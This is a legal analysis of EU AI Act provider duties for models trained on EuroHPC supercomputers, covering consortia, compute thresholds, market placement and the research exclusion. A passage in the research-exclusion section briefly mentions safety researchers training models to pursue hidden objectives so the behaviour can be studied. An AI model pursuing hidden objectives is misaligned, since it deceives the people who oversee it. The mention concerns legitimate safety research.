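A project on a public supercomputer usually involves several bodies. EuroHPC may own or co-own the machine while a national computing centre runs it. A ministry or an EU programme pays for the staff, a laboratory trains the model, and the laboratory or one of its partners publishes the weights.

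| Role | Typical body | Is it the provider? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner or operator of the machine | EuroHPC, a computing centre, a gigafactory consortium | No |
| Funder | The Commission, a ministry, a research council | Only if it has the model developed and releases it under its own name |
| Developer | A university, a company | Only if it also releases the model under its own name |
| Body that releases the model | Any of the above | Yes, if it developed the model or had it developed |

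Articles 53 and 55 put no duties on the operator of a supercomputer. The Commission's position that a developer remains the provider when it uploads its model to someone else's repository supports this reading. The supercomputer's operator has an even stronger case than the repository's host for not being a provider, because storing and distributing finished weights is closer to releasing a model than renting out processors is.

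But an operator can take on a second role, as gigafactories will when they host models for public users. If another company has already placed the hosted model on the EU market, that company remains the provider. If the consortium trains its own model and sells access under its own brand, the consortium is a provider like any other.

A developer outside the EU may clearly exclude the EU from the places where others can distribute or use its model. If a gigafactory operator obtains the model abroad anyway and builds it into a chatbot for European customers, the operator would count as the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines, even though it had no part in training it.

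Funders are harder to classify, because they often specify a model's minimum size, languages and licence. A funder that does all this could be said to "have" the model developed, but it would not be the provider unless it also released the model under its own name. An acknowledgement of EU funding in the documentation would not normally amount to that. A ministry that published the weights on its own website, under its own brand, would find it much harder to argue that it was not the provider.

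The roles can overlap, as in Spain's ALIA programme. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center operates MareNostrum 5, a EuroHPC machine, and used it to train the 40-billion-parameter ALIA model before publishing the weights. The Spanish government paid for the work and promotes ALIA as national infrastructure. The centre is a more natural provider than the government because it developed and published the model. Whether it also operates the computer is irrelevant.

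### Consortia

Many publicly funded models come from consortia, some of which are not legal entities. Under the Commission's guidelines, when a consortium has a model developed for it by different people or organisations and places it on the market, "usually the coordinator of the collaborative or the consortium is the provider". The consortium itself might be the provider instead, which under the guidelines needs a case-by-case assessment.

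artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the provider as typically the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts. This loses the order of preference in the original, where the coordinator is the usual answer and the consortium is the alternative.

The Commission does not explain why it prefers the coordinator, but it probably does so because a regulator needs an organisation it can contact. A coordinating university has staff and a bank account, which a consortium that exists only as a contract between its members lacks. The preference fits the definition less well when the model carries the consortium's name, because the coordinator is then not clearly releasing it under "its own" name.

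Treating the coordinator as the provider can put the duties on a partner that did little of the training. Universities often coordinate EU projects because they are good at administering grants, and the coordinator may depend on other members for the training data records and compute figures that the Act requires. A sensible consortium agreement would therefore name the provider before training starts and require the other members to give the provider what it needs. The agreement would be useful evidence of who the provider is, but it would not bind the Commission.

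### When a company takes over a university's model

If a university trains a general-purpose model on a public supercomputer and a company wants to build a product on it, who counts as the provider depends mainly on how the company gets the model.

If the university has already placed the model on the market, it remains the provider. Under the Act's rules for AI systems, the company is responsible for the product it builds. The company becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes pass the one-third test from step one.

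The university may be the provider even if it never publishes the model. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market when its developer first makes it available to another actor on the EU market, and it treats the developer as the provider. A university that licensed an unpublished model to a single start-up could therefore have to give that start-up documentation, and would need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Technology-transfer offices may not expect this, because they tend to think of the company as the one placing the model on the market.

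If the company instead ordered the model from the start, it had the model developed, and it is the provider if it also releases the model under its own name. The university is then in the same position as the software firm that worked for the health ministry.

The guidelines do not directly address a full transfer, in which a spin-off company buys all rights to a university's finished but unreleased model and publishes it unchanged. The spin-off neither developed nor commissioned the model, but it would be odd if nobody were the provider. Either the sale was the university's first supply of the model, which makes the university the provider, or the spin-off takes over the developer's position along with the rights. The second reading seems to fit the purpose of the Act better, because only the spin-off still controls the weights. If the spin-off continued the training before release, it would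 have a share in developing the model, which would mostly resolve the question of who the provider is.

### Models trained on EuroHPC machines

Developers have already trained several models above 10^23 FLOP on EuroHPC machines. The estimates below use the formula from step one, except the one for TildeOpen.

| Model | Machine | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Released by |
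| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domyn Edge | Leonardo (Italy) | 4 billion | 13 trillion | 3.1 × 10^23 | Domyn |
| OpenEuroLLM Prelude | Leonardo | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion (planned) | 5.5 × 10^23 when complete | OpenEuroLLM (checkpoints only) |
| EuroLLM-22B | MareNostrum 5 (Spain) | 22 billion | about 4 trillion (assumed) | 5.3 × 10^23 | EuroLLM consortium |
| TildeOpen | LUMI (Finland) | 30 billion | – | at most 2.8 × 10^24 | Tilde |
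| Apertus, for comparison | Alps (Switzerland) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Swiss public institutions |

All of them fall below the 10^25 threshold for systemic-risk models. Even a small model can need a lot of training compute. Domyn Edge has less than a fifth of EuroLLM-22B's parameters, but its developer used more than half as much compute to train it as was used for EuroLLM-22B.

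The two company models are the simplest cases. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, trained TildeOpen with 2 million GPU hours on LUMI that it won in a European Commission competition, according to the LUMI website. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes TildeOpen as an open-weight model for 34 European languages. At the theoretical top speed of LUMI's processors, those hours would provide at most about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a model of this size passes the lower mark after about 560 billion tokens, which is not much for a modern language model. Tilde developed TildeOpen and released it under its own name, so if the release counts as placing on the market, the provider is Tilde, not LUMI's operator or the Commission, which awarded the hours.

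The same goes for the Italian AI company Domyn. *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026) reported that it released Domyn Edge on 20 October 2026.

It is less clear who the provider of EuroLLM-22B is. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the model's technical report, announces the release of the base and instruction-tuned models, training data and code. The University of Edinburgh lists itself, Paris-Saclay University, the University of Amsterdam and the companies Unbabel and Naver Labs among the partners. CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe* credits doctoral students in industry-linked posts and a team in Lisbon, but attributes the release to the consortium. The table's token count for EuroLLM-22B is an assumption based on the figure of over 4 trillion that the EuroLLM website gives for two smaller models in the family.

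Under the Commission's guidelines, EuroLLM's coordinator would usually be the provider. The students would not be, because they did not release the model under their own names. An outside reader would still struggle to tell from these two announcements which institution should respond to the AI Office.

The ELLIS Institute Tübingen describes OpenEuroLLM as a consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and EuroHPC centres. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates it, and AMD Silo AI is co-leader. The usual rule would make Charles University, as coordinator, the provider of any model the consortium places on the market. But the co-leadership might give the Commission a reason to look more closely at who controls the releases.

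Some of the consortium's members also run supercomputers. Running one does not create a separate duty for them, but their staff can be part of the development team. In OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, an engineer at SURF, which runs the Dutch national supercomputer, describes working on the project's training runs.

In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM announced that it had received a public grant of more than 10 million GPU hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5, making it the first AI project with strategic access to several EuroHPC centres (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). It has used some of this time for experiments below the lower threshold, such as models with 2 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens (OpenEuroLLM, 2026), which need about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP each.

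The project's website also lists a 32-billion-parameter run. If that model is dense, its developers would need about 52 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, five times as many as they planned for Prelude. The run is therefore very likely to produce a general-purpose model without systemic risk.

OpenEuroLLM publishes intermediate versions of Prelude while training continues. The version the model card uses as an example had been trained on about 1.05 trillion tokens, using about 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the lower mark. Prelude crosses that mark at roughly 1.8 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the way through the planned run. After that, the project is publishing versions of what is probably a general-purpose model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The card describes them as research checkpoints that are not intended for production or deployment. Whether that label helps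 the project depends on the tests for release and research.

OpenEuroLLM is more explicit about regulation than most such projects. On its website, the project promises models that are "compliant" under EU regulations and lists evaluation of "alignment with the AI Act" among its goals. These statements do not settle which consortium member will take on the provider's duties.

Apertus is a useful comparison because its developers are outside the EU. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, and said they had taken the Act's transparency obligations into account. The Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Providers outside the EU normally have to appoint an EU representative, but the Act waives this for qualifying open-source models without systemic risk. Apertus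 is at 63% of the upper threshold, which makes it the closest model in the table to losing that exemption.

### Free computing time under Article 12b(11)

Article 12b(11) of the amended EuroHPC Regulation allows developers of "open-frontier AI models" to be given free computing time. Their projects must be European, be major drivers of innovation and win an EU-wide competition that EuroHPC organises. Member states may add their own computing time, but it does not count towards what they owe EuroHPC.

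The article as a whole is about gigafactories, but this paragraph also covers AI factories. EuroHPC can therefore use it before any gigafactory exists.

The models "shall be made widely available" to public authorities across Europe and to the scientific and business communities. The Council of the European Union did not define an open-frontier model, require a particular licence or say who must make the models available. The winner will almost always do so, and it then becomes the provider if its release counts as placing on the market. It could avoid that role only if another body, such as a public agency that had commissioned the model, released it under that body's own name.

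Free access under this rule does not make the EU the provider. The EU supplies the computing time and sets a condition for the release, but the winning project develops the model and puts its name on it. The rule also does not exempt the project from any part of the AI Act.

### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

On 13 February 2026, less than a month after the Council amended the regulation, the Commission and EuroHPC launched the first competition of this kind, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) sets out the terms. The announcement does not cite Article 12b(11), but the competition's release condition is nearly identical to the one in that article.

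The challenge was for a single project to train a model of at least 400 billion parameters, preferably with a mixture-of-experts design. The model is supposed to outperform state-of-the-art systems on a range of tasks. The prize was up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year.

According to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, applicants had to include at least one industrial company established in the EU and under EU control, while academic partners were optional. Applicants also had to commit to comply with the AI Act. CINECA, the Italian centre that operates Leonardo, described the requirement as "full alignment" with the Act and with open science, including open weights and architecture.

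The Act would bind the winner anyway if it placed a general-purpose model on the market, so much of this commitment repeats the law. The commitment could matter for open-source models, because the Act excuses many open-source providers from the two documentation duties, and it is unclear whether a winner that used this exemption would still be in "full alignment".

These terms are stricter than those of the Commission's earlier Large AI Grand Challenge, which Tilde and three other start-ups won in 2024. The LUMI website reports that the winners shared €1 million and 8 million GPU hours on LUMI and Leonardo. Each had to build a model of at least 30 billion parameters, according to CORDIS, the Commission's research news service. They could then release it under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish only their findings. A winner that chose the second option, which the 2026 rules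 removed, might never have become a provider.

On 19 June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by Domyn, as the winner (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The consortium includes two institutes of Fraunhofer, the German applied-research organisation. Its model will be open source and cover all 24 official EU languages. By late October, 葉 reported, the plan was for the model to have about 500 billion parameters and be released in 2027. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, said that Europe still needed more investment and that European companies had to be persuaded to use home-grown systems.

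Domyn is likely the provider, because it leads the consortium and, under the Commission's guidelines, the coordinator is usually the provider. The Commission chose the project and specified its minimum size, and EuroHPC JU (2026) describes its role as granting access to supercomputers. Neither the Commission nor EuroHPC JU becomes the provider unless it releases the model under its own name.

It is harder to say whether EUROPA will be a systemic-risk model. 2.5% of JUPITER's capacity is about 600 H100-equivalents running for a year, which would perform about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The grant covers 2.5% of the whole EuroHPC network, so it would pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold if the other machines add a third to JUPITER's capacity, which they probably do. But the consortium will use some of the grant for experiments that do not count towards the threshold.

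The model's design matters even more than the size of the grant. Training a dense model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the grant could plausibly supply. Training a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size on the same number of tokens would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP if it activated 50 billion parameters per token. Meeting the 400-billion-parameter minimum therefore does not by itself make the winner's model a systemic-risk model.

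EUROPA's goal of beating state-of-the-art systems looks ambitious, because even the full grant probably amounts to only about a third of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. If EUROPA succeeds anyway, the Commission could designate its model as posing systemic risk even if training used less than 10^25 FLOP. If training does cross that threshold, Domyn would find it awkward to argue that a model built to outperform the state of the art is not among the most advanced.

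## Step three: when a model counts as placed on the market

Most duties for a general-purpose model begin when its provider places it on the EU market, regardless of how much public computing time went into training it. Publishing the weights for anyone to download usually counts as placing the model on the market, even though nobody pays. The harder cases are free releases by universities, very large models still in training, and models that never leave the organisation that made them.

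### What counts as a release

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines placing a model on the market as making it available on the EU market for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Putting into service means supplying an AI system for its first use, including the supplier's own use. A laboratory can therefore put a chatbot into service for its own staff, but the Act has no equivalent term for the model inside it.

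The European Commission gives examples of how a provider can place a model on the market:

- uploading the weights to a public repository;
- offering the model through a cloud service or an API (an interface through which other software sends it requests);
- copying it onto a customer's own servers;
- building it into a web chatbot or a mobile app;
- using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights.

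The Commission still expects a case-by-case assessment, in line with the Blue Guide, its 2022 handbook on EU product rules.

A model can count as placed on the market even if its weights stay private. Under Recital 97, this happens when a provider builds its own model into its own system and then supplies that system or puts it into service. A computing centre that trains a model and offers it to the public only through a chat page would therefore have duties for both the chatbot and the model.

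Only a model's first release counts as placing it on the market, and this may happen earlier than the developers expect. The Commission treats all of a provider's work on a model, from the start of the main pre-training run, as part of one lifecycle. If OpenEuroLLM's uploads of unfinished versions of Prelude are commercial, the model will be on the market from the first version that counts as general-purpose, and publishing the finished model will not count as a new placing on the market. The label "research checkpoints" is some evidence of the project's intent, but the Apache 2.0 licence lets any company use the files in a product.

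### Is a free release by a university commercial?

The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. Non-profit organisations can engage in commercial activity, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not count. The relevant factors include how regularly the organisation supplies products, the products' characteristics and the organisation's intentions.

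*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* rejects an exemption for universities, but considers three arguments for one. The first is that freedom of science is a fundamental right in the EU. The second is that the Act is partly a product-safety law, and products come from industry rather than research. The third is that uploading a model can be seen as part of the research, since major machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish their models and code.

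According to the paper, "commercial activity" has a broad meaning that includes work in a professional context. The Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, but this does not describe a university researcher's work. The Act also lists public authorities among the possible providers.

The Act reduces the duties of providers that release open-source models without charging for them. This relief would be pointless if free releases were never commercial, which suggests that some are. But it would still have a purpose if it applied only to companies, so it does not settle whether a university's free release is commercial.

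*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that other EU laws differ from the AI Act on this point. A recital of the 2024 product liability directive treats free and open-source software from non-profit organisations as normally outside a business context, but the AI Act's definitions contain no such presumption. Universities can instead point to the Commission's decision to disregard non-commercial research models when it set its 10^23 FLOP threshold.

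Under the Blue Guide's factors, a doctoral student who posts a single model with a thesis has a good argument that the release is not commercial. The EuroLLM consortium has a weaker argument, because it has released several models, tuned some to follow instructions, and includes companies among its partners. A project that wins free computing time under Article 12b(11) must make its model widely available to businesses, so it would struggle to argue that it is acting outside a business context.

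A university could strengthen its position by licensing the model for research use only, as *Beware!* recommends, although the paper concedes that its advice does not suit general-purpose models well. Such a licence is also risky, because if the Commission decides that the release was commercial, the restriction disqualifies the university from the open-source relief. The university then has to produce documentation that it would not have had to produce under a more permissive licence.

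### What the pre-release exclusion covers

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release, whether or not the work is scientific. A company that plans to sell its model can therefore use the exclusion just as a university can.

Which activities qualify is not entirely settled. Pistillo leaves open whether the exclusion covers the whole development cycle, from planning through pre-training to later fine-tuning, or only parts of it. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's memo, puts all of these stages outside the Act. The article's wording supports the summary, since it refers to "any" such activity.

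The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception for models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. A 22-billion-parameter model that a laboratory is still testing is therefore not yet a general-purpose model in the legal sense, even if it can already do everything the finished version will do. Recital 97 describes the exception more narrowly, covering only models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping.

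Neither exception affects other EU law. Data protection rules apply to personal data in the training set from the first day. Copyright law also applies from the first day, including the opt-outs from text and data mining.

The exclusion also gives less freedom than it seems to, because once the provider releases the model, some duties cover how it was trained. The provider must document the training, unless the open-source relief applies. It must also have a copyright policy that covers the model's whole lifecycle, which the Commission counts from the start of pre-training. A team that kept no records of its data because the Act did not yet apply might be unable to comply later. The Commission accepts some gaps in the data records of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, but its guidelines contain no such allowance for newer ones.

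The research exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means temporarily trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, for example when a hospital uses a diagnostic tool on patients. If the provider meets the Act's conditions, such as having a testing plan, the trial does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) extended this option to more high-risk systems and allowed member states to set up similar schemes for products such as aircraft.

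These rules protect trials of systems, but the Act has no equivalent for models. If a laboratory gives ten companies early access to its model through an API and calls this a beta test, it has probably made the model available for the first time. Testing in-house would be safer, as would using outside testers who work on the laboratory's behalf and do not receive the model for their own use.

### Very large models in training

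For models above 10^25 FLOP, the pre-release exclusion conflicts with duties that seem to start during training. The duty to notify the Commission under Article 52 can arise before pre-training starts. The Commission also expects the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks continuously over the model's lifecycle, and to do so more thoroughly before key decisions.

According to Pistillo, signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice undertake to assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release, and to continue developing the model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. A provider that signs the Code therefore takes on obligations during training that it might otherwise have avoided under Article 2(8).

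There are at least three ways to reconcile the provisions:

- **The plan to release is decisive.** The early duties apply to anyone who trains a model intending to place it on the market. The Commission's guidelines fit this reading, because they ask for notification from providers that are training or planning such a model "with a view to placing" it on the market.
- **The duties apply in retrospect.** Nobody has to comply before release, but a provider that releases a model must then show that it managed the risks during training.
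- **The exclusion prevails.** Article 2(8) has no exception for large models, so a provider owes nothing until release, including notification.

The third reading has some force because much of the support for early risk management comes from recitals, which cannot override an article. But the duty to notify once a provider knows that a model "will" cross the threshold is in Article 52 itself. Under the third reading, that duty would still have some use, such as when a provider continues to train a model already on the market, but it would no longer give the Commission the advance warning it seems designed to provide.

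A public project that plans to release its model should probably follow the first reading. Notification takes little effort. Risk management during training is more demanding, because it may involve testing unfinished versions and protecting the weights on a shared supercomputer, but much of this would be hard to do afterwards. The AI Office also encourages informal contact during training. A project that does not intend to release its model has a much better case for not contacting the AI Office, unless using the model in-house already counts as placing it on the market.

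### Models that never leave the organisation

Developers often use a model themselves before outsiders can. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, for example. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour, and argues that this kind of internal deployment generally triggers the Act. For general-purpose models, the main argument runs as follows:

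1. The Act covers AI systems that a provider puts into service, and this includes systems for the provider's own use in the EU.
2. To be useful in-house, a model normally needs an interface, tools and permissions, which make it part of an AI system.
3. Under Recital 97, a provider that puts its own system into service with its own model inside has placed the model on the market.
4. The model duties therefore apply, even if nobody outside the organisation has received the model.

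The second step is probably right. The European Commission reasons similarly about AI agents, saying that they typically count as systems because they usually have some form of interface.

One objection is that nothing has been supplied to anyone. The Act applies to models only if they are placed on the market, which requires supplying them in the course of a commercial activity. It mentions "own use" only in the definition of putting into service, which does not cover models. A recital cannot add what the article leaves out, a principle Pistillo also uses to reject a generous reading of a different recital.

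Pistillo also argues that excluding in-house models would be odd, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on more dangerous general-purpose ones. This is less persuasive than it sounds, because the rules for systems would still apply to any system put into service for internal use, whatever model it contained. Only the separate duties for the model would be lifted.

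Recital 97 limits the argument by exempting a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo cites the European Commission's example of internal use to support a broad reading, but quotes only the words "used for internal processes". The full example includes both conditions, as does the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission therefore accepts that some internal use places a model on the market, which is a narrower position than Apollo Research's.

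For a public laboratory that uses its own general-purpose model, the likely results are:

| Use | Do the model duties apply? |
| --- | --- |
| Researchers test the model to improve it | Probably not, because this is development before release |
| Staff use it to summarise documents | Probably not, unless it is a systemic-risk model |
| The personnel office uses it to rank job applicants | Probably yes, because it affects people's rights |
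| A service the laboratory sells to companies depends on it | Probably yes, because it is essential to a service for others |
| A systemic-risk model helps to design the laboratory's next model | Disputed |

The tool for ranking applicants would also be a high-risk AI system, with separate requirements.

Apollo Research's argument is strongest for systemic-risk models. Recital 97, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, exempts purely internal processes but immediately adds that systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The pre-release exclusion may not help the laboratory in the last case in the table because, as Pistillo points out, Article 2(8) covers research and development *on* a model before release, but not research *with* it. The laboratory would then have to rely on the separate exclusion for scientific research, or argue that it has supplied nothing.

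Apollo Research itself calls the question open. It contrasts the Act with California's Senate Bill 53, which expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models. The Act has no similar provision, which is probably the best argument against Apollo Research's reading. But a public laboratory with a systemic-risk model would be unwise to rely on that argument without first asking the AI Office.

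### What open-source release changes

An open-source release still places a model on the market. If the release meets the conditions in Article 53(2), the provider is exempt from the two documentation duties but not from the other two duties. The Commission interprets these conditions strictly, and some common university practices would not meet them.

The licence must allow use for any purpose, including commercial ones. It can require users to credit the developers or share modified versions on the same terms, and it can contain proportionate safety restrictions. But it does not qualify if it limits the model to research, forbids redistribution or requires a separate licence from companies with many users. A winner of the 2024 Large AI Grand Challenge that released its model for non-commercial use only would not have qualified for the relief.

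The provider must not make money from access to the model. A university that offers it free to academics but charges companies would lose the relief, as would a gigafactory operator that offers its model only through its own paid platform. Optional paid support is acceptable if the model remains freely usable without it.

Collecting personal data can count as payment too. Many laboratories ask people to fill in a form before downloading the weights, often to report user numbers to a funder. Under the Commission's guidelines, a laboratory that requires personal data in such a form risks losing the relief unless it uses the data strictly for security. Laboratories may verify users for safety reasons if they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

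Finally, the information the provider publishes with the weights must cover the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a system. A good model card, the description developers usually publish with a model's weights, could cover much of this.

Systemic-risk models get no such relief, so Domyn will have to prepare both sets of documentation if EUROPA's model crosses 10^25 FLOP, even though it plans to publish the weights. The Commission can ask a provider to recall a model from the market, but nobody can retrieve copies that users have already downloaded. A provider that openly releases a model's weights therefore needs to finish its main risk assessment before publication.

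A smaller open model can lose the relief later if the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. The extra duties start when the Commission informs the provider. A public laboratory whose model might become widely used therefore has a reason to keep full training records, even while the Act does not require them.

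## Step four: the exclusion for scientific research

Under Article 2(6), the AI Act does not apply to a model or system that its developers built and put into service only for scientific research. Unlike the pre-release exclusion, which ends when a provider releases its model, the research exclusion can last as long as people use the model for science. It has no size limit and does not distinguish between universities and companies. The main dispute among legal scholars is whether a laboratory can post a model's weights online and still rely on the exclusion.

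### "Specifically developed" for a "sole purpose"

Because the article says "specifically developed", it matters why the developers built the model. Recital 25, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says the Act still applies to any other system that researchers might use. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) gives the example of a university that buys a company's system for diagnosing lung cancer and uses it only for research. The exclusion does not apply, because the company built the system for diagnosis.

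A team that uses a EuroHPC machine to study a commercial model is in a similar position, but the consequences for it are small because the company is still the model's provider. The team takes on a provider's duties only if it changes the model enough to meet the one-third test and then releases the result.

A general-purpose model can be developed "specifically" for scientific research, because the article is about the developers' purpose rather than what the model can do. For example, a laboratory could train a broadly capable model solely to study how the mix of languages in the training data affects reasoning. It would find it harder to argue that research was its sole purpose if it then tuned the model into an assistant and advertised it to businesses.

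The article refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo suggests that the "or" could mean one falls outside the Act without the other. For instance, if chemists build a tool on top of EuroLLM-22B for their own experiments, the exclusion could cover the tool even if it does not cover the model.

The word "sole" rules out mixed purposes. Meszaros and colleagues set out the four possible combinations:

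| Built only for research? | Used only for research? | Does the exclusion apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Unclear |
| No | No | No |

Their example of the unclear case is a hospital team that starts building a melanoma detector for patients, changes its mind and finishes it purely for research. They think the wording counts against the team but that this result would be illogical. A sensible solution would be to look at the system's purpose when its developers finish it. The melanoma team would then qualify, while the university that bought a finished diagnostic product would not.

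On public machines, the opposite change is probably more common, because a successful research model attracts commercial interest. The duties in Article 53 depend on placing the model on the market, so a university that starts licensing a former research model would presumably have to comply from then on, without having broken the law earlier. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether such a model loses the exclusion retroactively or can never leave research, but neither seems right.

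It would still need records from the research phase. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, ask whether developers must check a trained model for compliance back to its origin, which they call practically impossible. For general-purpose models, a team that kept good records can meet the Act's documentation duties.

### What counts as scientific research

The Act does not define scientific research and development. Recital 25 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) separately addresses "product-oriented research", which is covered only by the pre-release exclusion. The distinction between the two therefore matters once a model is in use.

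Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance per year. Product-oriented research includes developing a product or scaling up its production, for example in a pilot plant. Pistillo derives two tests from these definitions, scale and purpose.

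Some AI safety research would pass both. Researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave, such as by pursuing a hidden objective, so they can study the behaviour safely. Others train models in order to study how their internal computations work. By contrast, Pistillo would treat work on using processors more efficiently, or on fixing weaknesses in current AI systems, as product-oriented.

The scale test is a poor fit for supercomputers, which exist for experiments too large for an ordinary laboratory. The AI Act has no equivalent of the one-tonne limit, and Pistillo acknowledges that projects such as CERN's Large Hadron Collider are both scientific and enormous. The idea of controlled conditions is a better fit. A consortium could create such conditions by limiting who can use the weights, logging their use and keeping the model's answers out of operational decisions.

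A recital of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) supports a broader interpretation of scientific research, which includes technological development and privately funded work. But it does not contrast scientific research with product-oriented research, as Recital 25 of the AI Act does. If regulators applied the GDPR interpretation to the AI Act, that contrast would lose most of its meaning.

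The purpose test is hard to apply to research that can also serve a product. Pistillo notes that a provider may build its next models on a new learning method from basic research. Similarly, a consortium that trains small models to choose the best data for a planned release is doing research in the ordinary sense. The small models will often fall below 10^23 FLOP, in which case the consortium does not need the exclusion for them.

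The exclusion also covers a model's or system's "output", which in the Act includes predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The Act can otherwise apply to a foreign provider when people in the EU use its system's output. A laboratory outside the EU therefore does not come under the Act merely by sharing a pure research system's predictions with European colleagues.

A research model loses the exclusion if a hospital starts using its predictions to treat patients, because the model then no longer has only a research purpose. The exclusion also does not extend to a commercial model that a company trains on text the research model generated.

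### How a model can be "put into service"

Article 2(6) excludes AI models put into service for research, but the Act defines "putting into service" only for AI *systems*. Under a literal reading, no model could meet this condition, and the words "or AI models" would have no effect. Courts usually try to avoid such a result.

They could look at the system around the model. If researchers build a model into a laboratory tool, the model would go into service with the tool. This resembles the rule in Recital 97 on models that providers build into their own systems. But researchers who only run experiments on the weights might never create a system.

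A simpler solution is to give the phrase its everyday meaning, so that a model is in service once people use it for its purpose. This is probably closer to what the legislators intended, since Recital 25 treats systems and models alike.

Neither solution settles whether the exclusion covers publication. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* notes that the exclusion mentions putting into service but not placing on the market. The paper concludes that the exclusion covers in-house research and direct use by a research collaborator, but might not cover uploading the model to a public repository. Meszaros and colleagues treat the two alike, so they would also exclude a system placed on the market solely for research.

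If the exclusion never covered publication, it would do little for general-purpose models, because Article 53 applies only to models that have been placed on the market. The exclusion would help only in unusual cases, such as when in-house use or sharing between partners counts as placing a model on the market.

Recital 109 suggests that the legislators intended a broader exclusion. It says that people who develop or use models for scientific research do not need to comply with the duties of model providers, but should be encouraged to do so voluntarily. Since those duties apply only to providers that place a model on the market, the recital would be almost pointless unless it covered some researchers who release one.

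Pistillo warns against relying on this recital. The recital refers to people who develop *or* use models for research, whereas the article requires both, and a recital cannot override an article. This is a good objection to exempting a commercially developed model because scientists use it. It is weaker against using the recital to interpret "put into service", because the article leaves the meaning of that term unclear for models.

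*Beware!* also questions whether Article 2(6) covers general-purpose models, because it says only "AI models". The paper suggests that these models have separate exceptions, including the one in Recital 109. This reading seems unlikely, because the Act's separate duties for models apply only to general-purpose ones. An exclusion covering only other models would therefore have almost no effect.

### The narrow and wide readings

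On the narrow reading, any operational or commercial use ends the exclusion, even years later. EU courts generally interpret exceptions strictly, and the words "specifically" and "sole" both limit this one. Recital 25 supports the narrow reading by keeping other systems used in research under the Act. Hacker and colleagues go further in a 2023 paper cited by Pistillo, arguing that any public release probably ends the exclusion because a released system is unlikely to serve science alone.

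The wide reading starts from Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the freedom of scientific research. The EU must respect the Charter when it applies the Act, and Recital 25 also refers to the freedom of science. Publication is part of science, because other researchers often cannot check a result without the model behind it. On this view, a laboratory that publishes weights so that others can reproduce its findings is still acting solely for research, even if companies can download the weights too.

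*Beware!* replies that the Act already protects the freedom of science through its exclusions, which do not cover everything scientists do. This reply is incomplete, because the Charter also affects how courts interpret the exclusions. The paper also cites the Oxford dictionary, which defines research as systematic investigation. Researchers can investigate something without uploading a model, so the upload may not be part of the research. But a dictionary definition is weak evidence in a field where researchers routinely publish their models.

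A better reply to the wide reading is that the Charter permits proportionate limits on the rights it protects. The two duties that still apply to a qualifying open-source model below 10^25 FLOP take some work but hardly prevent anyone from doing science. The argument from academic freedom would be stronger if the Commission applied the full systemic-risk duties to a university.

*Beware!* calls for the EU to confirm that researchers are free to publish their models, by amending the Act or issuing an authoritative interpretation. It suggests labelling such releases "pre-compliant research publications", with safeguards to stop companies from using them to avoid their duties.

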